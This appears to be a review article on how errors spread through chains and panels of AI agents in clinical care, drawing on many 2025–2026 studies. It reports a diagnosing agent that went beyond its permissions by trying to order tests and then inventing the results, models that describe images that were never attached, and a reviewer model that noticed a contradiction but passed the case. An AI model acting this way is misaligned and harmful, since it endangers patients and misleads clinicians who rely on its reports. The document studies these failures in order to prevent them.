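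These figures assume that the ECG and ultrasound models make independent errors. A positive ultrasound result multiplied the odds of disease by 83.5 in the test data, and Goto and colleagues applied the same number to patients whom the ECG model had already selected. At the first hospital group, 3.9% of the selected patients had the disease, which is odds of about 0.041. Multiplying by 83.5 gives odds of 3.4, or a predictive value of about 77%. If healthy patients with suspicious ECGs also tend to have suspicious ultrasounds, the multiplier should be smaller. Halving it would reduce the predictive value to about 63%. Goto and colleagues also had no confirmed diagnoses for these patients, so they judged the ECG model against the ultrasound model's output, and the ultrasound model's errors affect the estimate for the ECG model.

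Updating the upstream algorithm changes the mix again. If a new version of A had a specificity of 80% instead of 90%, B would receive 1,800 false alarms instead of 900. Even with independent errors, the chain's predictive value would fall from 90.5% to 82.6%, while the team responsible for B would see no change in their own product. Apart from filtering, treatment can also alter the data that later algorithms receive.

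### Why separately built models fail together

Safety-critical software sometimes uses several versions of a program, written by separate teams, on the assumption that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that such versions do not fail independently. According to the accompanying theory, some inputs are hard for everyone, so failures coincide even when the teams work separately.

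Another problem is that developers train language models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. A hospital that upgrades every agent to the best available model may therefore get fewer mistakes overall, but a larger proportion will be ones that no other agent notices.

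*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the vote includes weak models and the best model is known only after the test. But on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, so the vote missed an available right answer on about 14% of all questions.

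Using different kinds of model helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites one experiment in which a vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131, and another in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found less benefit when it compared pairs of simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Disagreement within a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate classifier's mistakes, and taking the two from different model families made almost no difference.

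None of these results comes from patient care, and the amount of overlap will differ between tasks. In medical imaging, models can also fail together because developers often build several products on the same pretrained component. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) audits software that outlines structures in scans, counting the cases on which models with a common component fail together. A doctor may not be an independent check either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that an LLM trained on medical writing may absorb the same mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians, and that only testing both on the same cases can show whether it has.

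### When agents rewrite one another's text

A fracture detector passes on a flag, which B can confirm or reject. Agents built on LLMs usually pass on prose, which the next agent can also reword, shorten or build on. Three papers from 2026 model what happens to errors in such chains. None is clinical; their experiments use general-knowledge topics, company accounts and question-answering tests.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic result. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an LLM presents as fact. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as black holes and vaccines. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. They split every answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, had an LLM judge them as well, and combined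 the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

Jamshidi and colleagues calculated an amplification factor by dividing the last agent's score by the first agent's, so a value below 1 means that errors shrank. The factor was 0.837 for chains of two agents and 0.645 for chains of three, where the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next, and classed 35% of the transitions as corrections, 19% as weakened errors, 21% as unchanged errors and 7% as errors that got worse.

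But factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. In 11% of transitions the next agent deleted the claim, and in about 4% it corrupted or removed a correct claim. Deleting a doubtful sentence about black holes improves the score and does little harm, but deleting one about a possible fracture could cause the fracture to be missed. A single agent with access to reference documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain (0.352), but also the highest accuracy of the methods compared (0.815).

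Some of the improvement may also come from the order of the models rather than from agents correcting one another. Jamshidi and colleagues report the same average score for GPT-5.3 as for first agents, and the same average for LLaMA-3-70B as for third agents. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, so scores may improve along the chain partly because the last model scores better. In a further test with other orders, chains ending in GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, well below the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored in first place, so some of the reduction seems real.

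A later agent can correct a false statement about photosynthesis because it learned about photosynthesis in training. This may not carry over to hospitals, because an agent cannot learn from training whether a particular patient's wrist is broken. It would have to look at the X-ray, and in many networks it receives only the label.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

The amplification factor describes a chain that has already run. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use measurements of each agent to try to predict how a system will respond to an error. Their method, REPA, starts by running the same question twice, once normally and once with an error planted in the input. Another LLM, the observer, scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs.

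From many such pairs, REPA estimates how changes in upstream messages combine to change each agent's input, and how much a change in that input changes the agent's output. It then combines these estimates along the connections between agents. In a simplified version with one number per agent, suppose the first agent's output changes by 0.6 for each unit of change in its input, and the second agent's by 0.5. A change of 1 in the first agent's input then changes the second agent's output by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Where several routes lead to the final answer, REPA adds their contributions. The full version uses a matrix for each agent, because it tracks four kinds of error and one kind can cause another.

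Yu and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models of different sizes, in six arrangements including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate. REPA predicted well which conditions would be most sensitive to error, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 between its predictions and the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. A direct statistical fit from the planted error to the final output, ignoring the steps between, had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.58.

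It was much worse at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the direct fit's error of about 0.25. The scores also measure how much an answer changes, not the probability that it is wrong. A hospital might use a method like this to choose which connection to test first, but could not use it to estimate how many patients would receive a wrong result.

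In the experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when every agent received the planted error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. Athni's hypothetical network, where the room and triage agents share one label, is closer to the first case.

### Why a final check caught so little

One way to catch errors that survive a chain is to check the result at the end. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested this with four agents that together write financial reports. The first extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third turns them into prose, and the fourth reviews the text. Each agent sees only what the previous one wrote. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the first agent's output, across 140 questions.

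They describe an error that starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and is finally "invisible" in an approved conclusion. In a medical equivalent, one agent might measure a lung nodule incorrectly. The next would use that measurement to calculate a growth rate, another would write that the nodule is growing rapidly, and the summary that reaches the doctors would recommend a biopsy. Each version is harder to check against the scan than the one before. An LLM judge without access to the source documents detected 72% of the false numbers in the first agent's output and 51% of those in the last agent's.

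Singh and Pawar then compared three arrangements that used the same kind of automatic check, a program that compares numbers with reference values.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

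The final check made almost no difference, which Singh and Pawar attribute mainly to the rewriting. A simpler explanation is that the final check could flag an error but not correct it, because no agent came after it. The 2.3-point gap is probably just variation between runs. In a separate experiment, comparing the final reports with the source data still exposed 67% of the false numbers, down from 92% at the first stage. So a final check that could send reports back might have done far better than 58.4%, though still worse than an early one.

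Their mathematical model has a similar weakness. It is a Markov model, so it assumes that an error's chance of getting past the next check depends only on its current state. They put these chances at 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% for the three checks, and multiply them to predict that 10.6% of errors survive, compared with the 16.2% they measured. But they calculated all three chances from the full set of 346 errors. Earlier checks had already corrected many of these, so the third check had fewer left to catch. The 89.3% therefore overstates the chance that a remaining error gets past the third check.

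The advice to check early has better support. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The experiment's design favours the first check somewhat, because the researchers planted every error just before it. A mistake that the third agent made on its own would need a later check. Singh and Pawar recommend more generally checking just before a step that will make a claim hard to verify, wherever parallel results merge, and before anything enters a shared memory. In Athni's network, that means checking the fracture label before the room and triage agents use it, and again before an LLM writes about it in the patient's record.

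Hospitals could automate only part of this checking. The financial checks had reference values to compare with, and software can likewise confirm that a summary has the right patient, the right side of the body and the same measurement as the original report. But there is no reference value for whether a new X-ray shows a fracture, so checking that label requires a second reading, which can repeat the first one's errors.

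### What earlier checks cost

The checks in the financial experiment added only about 0.9 seconds in total, and in 266 interventions they rejected a correct value only once. Their main drawback was missing information. In 87 of the 266 cases, the check removed the false number but the next agent did not include the right one. This helps explain the lower consistency score, which measures whether the parts of a report agree with each other, not whether its figures are true. In a clinical chain, an omission could be dangerous if a later program treats a missing finding as a negative one.

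Other research on agents also supports early checks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they inherited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs, none of them clinical, and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first visible symptom. In one subset, invented facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after a median of 8.5. The figure for misread observations comes from only ten cases, but they are the closest equivalent to a misread scan.

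In one simulation, *Toward Vibe Medicine* (2026) planted an upstream error in each clinical case and gave the cases to a diagnostic agent, a treatment agent, or both in sequence. The two-agent chain's total score on eight measures of quality was 2.23 points higher than the diagnostic agent's and 7.67 points higher than the treatment agent's. This is some evidence that a downstream agent can compensate for an upstream mistake. But the measures include completeness and clarity of reasoning as well as error detection, so the total doesn't show what proportion of the planted errors reached the treatment plan.

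*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* gives a rule for when a check is worthwhile. In the same symbols as before, a check prevents (1 − g)ρm errors per case, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that number multiplied by the cost of an error. Suppose 8% of inputs are wrong, the step itself makes errors in 5% of cases, and the check catches half of the inherited errors. The check then prevents 3.8 errors per 100 cases. If only 1% of inputs are wrong, it prevents about 0.5. It doesn't prevent the errors that the step itself adds, so when most mistakes arise there, the money is better spent on improving the step.

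*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), another theoretical paper, adds that a check may use computation that would otherwise be available for the agents' own work. The check then helps only if it prevents more errors than the agent would have avoided by using that computation on the original task.

The cost rule also assumes that a check does not harm correct results. This was nearly true of the program that compared financial figures, but it is not true of a second fracture detector. In the invented example with independent errors, B removes 810 of A's 900 false alarms but also rejects 95 of the 950 fractures that A correctly found.

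## Why can good components make a bad system?

Calculations of how errors move along a chain assume that each component is as accurate in the chain as it was on its own. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this assumption with agents built on LLMs. They connected the best model for each of three jobs, and the combination ranked 24th of the study's 26 multi-agent systems for diagnostic accuracy.

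### Three jobs and 2,400 patients

The cases came from the records of 2,400 patients who arrived at a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The agents worked only on stored records, so they did not affect anyone's care.

A gathering agent read the patient's history and requested physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans. Another LLM looked up the results in the record. An interpreting agent labelled each laboratory value as high, normal or low. A diagnosing agent then ranked the likely diseases.

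Bedi and colleagues set aside 20 cases for writing the agents' instructions and split the other 2,380 in half. On the first 1,190, eight models each did all three jobs alone. GPT-4o scored highest at gathering, GPT-4.1 at interpreting and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosing. Some margins were small. Gemini, for example, diagnosed 78.0% of the patients correctly, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o. The researchers combined the three winners into a system they called Best of Breed and used the remaining 1,190 cases to compare it with the alternatives.

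Best of Breed diagnosed 67.7% of the patients correctly. The best multi-agent system reached 77.4%, about 10 points higher, and the best single agent reached 75.6%. The 77.4% is slightly inflated because the researchers identified the best system only after seeing all the results. The median multi-agent system scored about 73%, still about 5 points above Best of Breed.

### How the chain came to invent test results

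The trouble started with how Bedi and colleagues scored information gathering. They divided the share of guideline-recommended kinds of test that an agent covered by the number of tests it requested per patient, which rewards an agent for requesting few tests. To stop an agent from winning by requesting almost none, they also required it to cover more than half of the recommended kinds.

Working alone on the first set of cases, GPT-4o covered 64% of the recommended kinds of laboratory tests. As the gatherer in Best of Breed, on the second set, it covered 46%, which would have disqualified it. Its score still rose, from 0.107 to 0.13, because it requested fewer tests. It requested 1.7 laboratory tests per patient, while the gatherer in the best system requested 4.3 and covered 71% of the recommended kinds. Across all the systems, this score had no relationship with diagnostic accuracy.

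When the gathering agent reported that it had finished, the orchestrator moved the case on without checking whether anything important was missing. The diagnosing agent had no permission to order tests and could not send the case back to the gathering agent. In 165 of the 1,190 cases (13.87%), the diagnosing agent tried to order tests anyway and then made up the results. This is probably because an LLM produces likely continuations of a text, and a request for a test is usually followed by a result. The best system made up results in only five cases (0.42%).

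Bedi and colleagues examined the 174 patients whom the best system diagnosed correctly and Best of Breed did not. They attributed 81 of these failures to invented results, 63 to insufficient information and 30 to other causes. Their explanation, that missing information led to invented results, is plausible but incomplete. They found that too little information was gathered in only 84 cases in the whole test set, so by their count at least 81 of the 165 cases with invented results had enough information.

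### Did the models misunderstand one another?

Bedi and colleagues suggest that models from different families have different "communication styles", so information gets lost between them. Systems with three different models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.8% for systems with two and 74.3% for systems that used one model throughout, but these differences could be due to chance. The researchers required a p-value below 0.0167 because they made several comparisons, and the lowest they found was 0.039.

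Another, simpler explanation is that four of the six three-model systems used GPT-4o as the gatherer. The study's full results show that GPT-4o did badly in that role regardless of which models came after it.

| Gatherer | Interpreter | Diagnoser | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% (best system) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% |
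| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% (Best of Breed) |

Replacing only the gatherer in Best of Breed with Claude or Llama raised accuracy by about 5 points. Both replacements made the system more mixed, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer. A chain of three GPT-4o agents, which had no differences in style, reached only 71.0%. The best system combined models from Google and OpenAI. Each agent also received the complete conversation so far, so the diagnosing agent didn't depend on another model's summary.

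The number of tests is also only part of the explanation. As a gatherer, GPT-4.1 requested about five laboratory tests per patient, but its systems reached only 69% to 72%. *STAGE-Med* (2026) similarly found that, on hospital records, letting each of three agents take 24 steps instead of six raised accuracy only from 35.5% to 38.0%, while the amount of text the models processed grew more than fourfold. In one pancreatitis case, a finding near the liver led a system to recruit a liver specialist agent, and the system's later questions followed that early guess.

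The choice of diagnoser also affected accuracy. With GPT-4o as the gatherer and GPT-4.1 as the interpreter, Llama diagnosed 71.9% of cases correctly, Claude 70.6% and Gemini 67.7%. Gemini had been selected as the best diagnoser when it ordered its own tests, but it did worst of the three when another agent decided when to stop testing. The models were incompatible in that sense, but the results do not show that they misunderstood one another.

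### Do newer models have the same problem?

Developers have since replaced every model in the study, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly with 2026 models. A repeat would also need to cover more than four diseases and more than one hospital. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) offers 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, though the cases come from the same family of hospital records.

Related studies have mixed results. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams from one company. This is evidence against a general communication problem, although those agents held a conversation instead of passing a case along a chain. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) found that the best combination for non-clinical tasks was often not made up of the best individual models, but picking the strongest models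 worked on one benchmark of hard science questions.

Dividing the work can also help. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave models batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. With 80 tasks in a batch, a single agent got 16.6% right, while an orchestrator that sent each task to its own worker got 65.3%. These workers could mostly work independently, whereas the diagnosing agent in Best of Breed relied on other agents.

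Repairing the weakest step in a chain may make the whole chain worse. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a four-step customer service agent for an online shop and found that the step that selects a tool caused the most harm. Adding examples of corrected mistakes to that step's instructions made two of three versions of the agent worse. Yoon and Kim hypothesize that later steps had adapted to the usual errors. However, replacing the step's output with the correct choice greatly improved the two versions where they tried it. This suggests that a hospital should retest the whole chain after changing one component, even if the change looks like an improvement.

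### What a summary leaves out

Many chains pass on less information than Bedi and colleagues' did, because each agent sees only the previous agent's message. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance. It tested chains on mathematics problems, using the same model for every step so that differences between models could not affect the results. In one arrangement, the model received only the previous step's output at each step. In the other, it also received the original problem.

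In the worst case, the share of problems solved by the model gemma-3-12B fell from 79.5% with a single request to 15.0% with several steps, when later steps saw only the previous message. Showing those steps the original problem as well raised the share to 55.5%. Adding meaningless text of similar length did not help, so the benefit came from the content of the original problem.

Much of the loss came from telling the first step to list "the numerical quantities given". The resulting list tended to leave out how the quantities were related. In a three-step chain, also asking for the relationships cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0, and it reduced the loss for all nine models on that benchmark. A clinical list could similarly record a high white cell count and abdominal pain but omit that the pain started two days before the fever.

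Bu and colleagues also tested where to show the original again if only one step could see it. In a chain with one summarizing step, showing it to the next step recovered most of the loss. Showing it to the step before the summary was slightly worse than doing nothing on one of the two benchmarks. The tests used small, freely available models on mathematics problems, so the size of the effect in hospitals is unknown. But showing the original after the summary makes sense for a network like Athni's, where the program that receives the fracture label is the one that needs to reopen the X-ray.

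### Perfect radiology tools and real ones

An agent that runs other software has to pass data in the form each tool expects. *How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-part benchmark that tests this. One part has 2,200 invented patient records and simulated tools that always work. The other has 165 real cases, with chest X-rays or brain MRIs, and real programs that the agent must run.

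Even with perfect tools, the best model in the latest version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 69% of regular tasks and only 33% of the hardest. As the number of unnecessary tools grew, its planned sequence of tools moved only slightly further from the correct one, but the rate at which it carried out its plan fell from 86% to 43%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong intermediate outputs and mismatched inputs. For example, an agent might send an organ's outline to a program that needs a tumour's.

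Each measure on the real cases had a ceiling, the score expected if every tool performed as its developers reported and the agent made no mistakes. On average, the ceiling was 15.5% higher than the best score. For diagnosis, the best accuracy was 47.6% and the ceiling was 57.7%. Part of this gap may come from the tools doing worse on these images than their developers reported, rather than from hand-offs.

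In another test, agents lacked a necessary tool but could have software build a replacement. Zheng and colleagues analysed 100 failures, of which 48 occurred because the agent recognised what it needed but set the tool up incorrectly. Only nine occurred because the agent failed to notice that it needed to build one.

### The wrong patient

Data can also be complete and correctly formatted but belong to another patient. *Clinical Agents Don’t Care*, a 2025 experiment with real emergency department records, asked agents to copy diagnosis codes from visit headers into patient records. Each batch contained ten visits by one patient. The researchers altered one visit by swapping in another patient's header, changing one digit of the record number or shifting the age. Agents could write "UNKNOWN" if unsure.

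Six models made 1.2 million tool calls. GPT-4.1 flagged a completely swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never caught the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat identified no mismatches, though it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. The agents could therefore copy a code perfectly into the wrong person's record. They might do better with an explicit instruction to check identity. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) found that LLMs reviewing other agents' work for planted errors detected wrong identifiers much better than missing steps. But in nine of 40 "safe" verdicts that the researchers examined, the reviewing model had identified a contradiction with the record and passed the case anyway.

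An agent can identify the right patient but use data from the wrong visit. *ClinLens* (2026) applied checks in a fixed order to 1,010 attempts at clinical data analysis. The agents matched the right patient in 89.0% of attempts, but only 5.8% also matched the right hospital episode. Mistakes included attaching the wrong heart ultrasound to an admission. In a hospital network, an old scan could make a treated disease look current.

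The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* recommends that software use fixed rules to check patient identifiers before data reach an agent. These checks would catch a changed digit, but not a mistake made consistently from the start, such as scanning the wrong person under a valid number.

A model may not detect from an image's content that it has been swapped. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaced chest X-rays with X-rays for which the opposite answer was correct. Four systems that did use the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

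### When the image never arrives

A failed upload or a broken link can leave a model with a question about an image but no image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on questions from 20 medical and general categories with the images removed. On average, the models described details of the missing images, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

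The invented findings also tend towards disease. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that had not been provided, its common answers included serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. A downstream program could treat such an answer as an urgent finding.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested newer models in a format closer to a hand-off. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis, the reasoning and whether an image was present. No image was attached, but the request stated that there was one. Most requests also gave the age, sex and race of an invented patient.

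GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses for every description of a patient, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined to give one. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly declined too, but when the request mentioned a skin mole on a 65-year-old white man, it answered melanoma in 94 of 100 attempts. With "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", it declined all 100 times. A test that used only one wording could therefore have made Claude look either safe or dangerous.

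In 62 of the 94 melanoma answers, the diagnosis field contained "melanoma" even though the reasoning included a statement that the image was missing. A program that read only the diagnosis field would have missed this warning, which a doctor reading the whole form would have seen.

Vohra suggests requiring the diagnosis to be left blank whenever the form records that no image is present. This would not have worked here if the model filled in the image field itself, because it recorded that an image was present in all 100 attempts. The routing software should set that field instead, after checking that the file arrived and opens.

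### What a safer hand-off would contain

These failures suggest a specification for the message that one program sends to the next. The table applies this specification to an X-ray and the accompanying blood tests.

| Part of the message | What the sender provides | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Numbers for the patient, visit and image, which software copies from the order | Rejects the message if any number differs from the order |
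| Image status | "Received", "missing" or "unreadable", which routing software sets | Accepts no finding unless the status is "received" |
| Finding | "Fracture", "no fracture" or "not assessed" | Never treats "not assessed" as "no fracture" |
| Each required test | A result, or "pending", "not done" or "unavailable" | Sends the case back, or to a person, if it needs the missing result |
| Source | A link to the original image and report | Opens the original when its decision depends on details the message omits |

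Parts of this design already exist in research systems. At a children's hospital, *RESCUE* connects four agents that screen records for rare diseases. Each agent passes one defined output to the next, and the system saves its progress so that an interruption does not lose work. *The Large Cancer Assistant (LCA)* (2026) checks the format of each message and has an explicit value for failure. In ten ordinary runs, every message was valid and the orchestration added about 0.04 milliseconds. These tests show that the checks are practical and add little delay, but they did not measure whether patients would receive fewer wrong diagnoses.

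There is better evidence for giving agents explicit guidance about the status of records, although the benefit depends on the model. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), agents answered questions from patient charts, and this guidance raised the main group's success rate from 40.7% to 51.3%. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 35.9% to 80.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change. A hospital should therefore enforce status rules in ordinary software where it can, instead of relying on an agent to follow them.

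Agents seem unreliable in general at deciding when to stop. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence allowed. Zheng and colleagues found that asking agents to verify their inputs before using a tool helped less consistently than giving them worked examples or dividing the job among a planner, an executor and a summariser.

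Required fields can also do harm, because a program that must fill in a name may invent one. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write notes from the audio of consultations, and found about 49 distinct errors in which they made up details of a patient's identity. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. These scribes had no patient record to check for the name. Forms should accept "unknown" as a valid entry, and programs should take a patient's identity from the record wherever possible.

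A rigid form may also lack a field for important information. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) rewrote medical exam cases in patients' own words, which lowered the accuracy of 12 models by about ten points. Converting these accounts into a structured form lost more information and lowered accuracy further, while restating them as clinical descriptions halved the drop. But the restatements often included invented details, so a receiving program would still need the patient's original words.

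Refusing bad input has the most direct support. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) adds a check that catches blank images and images unrelated to the question before the model's answer is returned. In one example, a model reported a large mass in the pituitary gland from a blank image, and the check replaced this with a statement that it could not answer. Withholding the 30% of answers for which the check's confidence was lowest removed more than half of the remaining risk of an invented description. A hospital would need staff to handle the withheld cases, many of which might have been fine.

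## Do agents that discuss a case catch each other's mistakes?

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on one model's answer can give a case to a panel of agents. They take roles such as radiologist or surgeon and comment on one another's reasoning, and a final agent combines the results. As in a hospital team meeting, one agent should notice what another has missed, and any disagreement should be a sign to the doctor that the case is uncertain.

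In a real meeting, the members bring different information. The radiologist has studied the scans and the pathologist has examined the tissue. But the agents in a panel often share the same case description and underlying model, so a "radiologist" may differ from a "surgeon" only by a line in its instructions.

Such a panel risks what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls false consensus, where agents agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake separately, much as the two commercial fracture detectors missed many of the same injuries, and discussion does little to correct mistakes they share. Discussion also creates pressure to agree, and an agent with the right answer may give way to the others because developers train LLMs to be agreeable.

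### Six panels compared with single models

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared six panel designs with single models and then examined the discussions for failures. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six public datasets. Three datasets are text only (US medical licensing questions, harder specialist questions, and questions about research abstracts), and the other three contain questions about pathology or radiology images.

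The study tested each panel with four LLMs per dataset, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its 14,400 "cases" are therefore 14,400 runs on 600 questions, and none affected a patient. All agents in a panel used the same LLM, so any difference from that LLM working alone should come from the collaboration. Adding up the published results for all datasets and models gives these totals.

| System | How it reaches an answer | Correct |
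|---|---|---|
| Single model | Answers alone | 73.7% |
| MAC | Agents without special roles debate until a supervisor finds agreement | 74.3% |
| ColaCare | Agents in set medical roles review a joint summary until they agree | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | One agent takes easy questions, and specialists or teams take harder ones | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | Agents revise their answers after reading the others', then vote | 73.6% |
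| MedAgents | The system recruits specialists for each question, who review a joint report | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | Reviewers check a first analysis for ethics, emergencies and errors | 70.2% |

Five of the six panels scored within one percentage point of the single models, a difference too small to show which was better. If three agents were each right 73.7% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 83% of the time. The panels scored far below that, although they make many more calls to the model than a single model does.

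Panels and single models differed more on some sets of questions than they did on average. On one set of radiology images, Gemini 3 Flash alone answered 69 of 100 questions correctly, and all six panels did better, with 72 to 79. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-5.2 alone got 77 of 100 right, and all six panels did worse, with 67 to 72. On the specialist questions, single models were right only 40.5% of the time, while ColaCare reached 44.5%. Panels may help on some kinds of question, but with only 100 questions in each comparison, chance could explain many of the differences.

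### Ten ways a discussion can fail

To find out what happened in the panels' discussions, Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 logs. GPT-5.2 described the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted its descriptions into ten types of failure. Two experts then labelled another 360 logs and found no failures outside the ten types. Finally, an automated auditor running on Gemini 3 Flash checked for each type at set points in the 14,400 runs, without influencing the agents.

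| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | States an observation that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| | Ignores the image or other required input | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Repeats first views without adding anything | 98.42% |
| | Gives only generic reasoning in a specialist role | 42.73% |
| | Recruits the wrong specialists | 22.71% |
| | Leaves conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33% |
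| Decision | Trusts an opinion because of its source (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| | Contradicts its own earlier decision | 18.53% |
| | Overlooks contradictions behind a shared answer | 5.48% |
| | Lets a wrong majority override a correct minority | 5.11% |

In one pathology case, a panel of agents was asked whether a photograph showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, a dense region of the skull that contains the inner ear. One agent gave the right answer but described the scene as surgery and a white specimen label as a "surgical clamp". The photograph actually showed a post-mortem specimen. No other agent corrected the description, and all the agents eventually agreed on the wrong answer.

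Zhu and colleagues attribute the change of answer to the false description. The log is consistent with that explanation, but proving it would require rerunning the discussion with the description corrected. The case also shows that checking only an agent's answer is not enough, because the agent that introduced the error had answered correctly.

The auditor found unsupported observations in about 2% to 4% of the agents' first analyses of text questions, and in 15% to 23% of their first analyses of images. The choice of model made an even larger difference. On images, the rate was 3.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 40.2% for Qwen-3VL, a much smaller model. A hospital using a weak image model might therefore gain more from replacing it than from adding more copies of it to a panel.

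Authority bias was also most common with images, affecting 41% to 48% of cases in those datasets. In one case about a pelvic CT scan, two agents kept the same answer in the second round, but the summarizing agent adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". Every agent ran on the same model, so the "Radiology" agent lacked the years of extra training that often make it sensible to defer to a hospital radiologist about a scan.

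Following the majority was not reliable either. In another case, the agent in the radiology role correctly reported that the brain's ventricles were enlarged, but the panel sided with two other agents who thought the ventricles were normal. Someone still has to look at the scan again, whether the panel follows the specialist or the majority.

### How much do the failure rates mean?

The study found repeated views in 98.42% of cases, but this figure is one of its least informative because a case counts if even one reviewer repeats an earlier view at any point. Individual reviews repeated an earlier view 86.89% of the time. If three reviewers each did so independently at that rate, at least one would do so in 99.8% of cases.

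A reviewer that repeats an earlier answer is not necessarily making a mistake, since the answer may be right. Repetition was harmful in a question about whether ultrasound guidance helps when putting a catheter into the jugular vein. In the study, ultrasound had helped 52 patients and made no difference to the other 188, so the correct answer was "maybe". Three agents said yes because of the 52, and a reviewer repeated the argument without mentioning the 188. By contrast, an agent reviewing a study of breathing tubes inserted into patients in helicopters changed its answer after noticing that two misplaced tubes could not be dismissed when there were only 30 attempts.

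Zhu and colleagues also report that authority bias becomes more common as discussions continue, appearing in 35% of first-round summaries and 69% of third-round ones. But most panels stopped early, so there were 4,802 first-round summaries and only 96 third-round ones. The cases that reached a third round were those the agents had struggled to settle, and they might have shown more authority bias even if the extra rounds had no effect.

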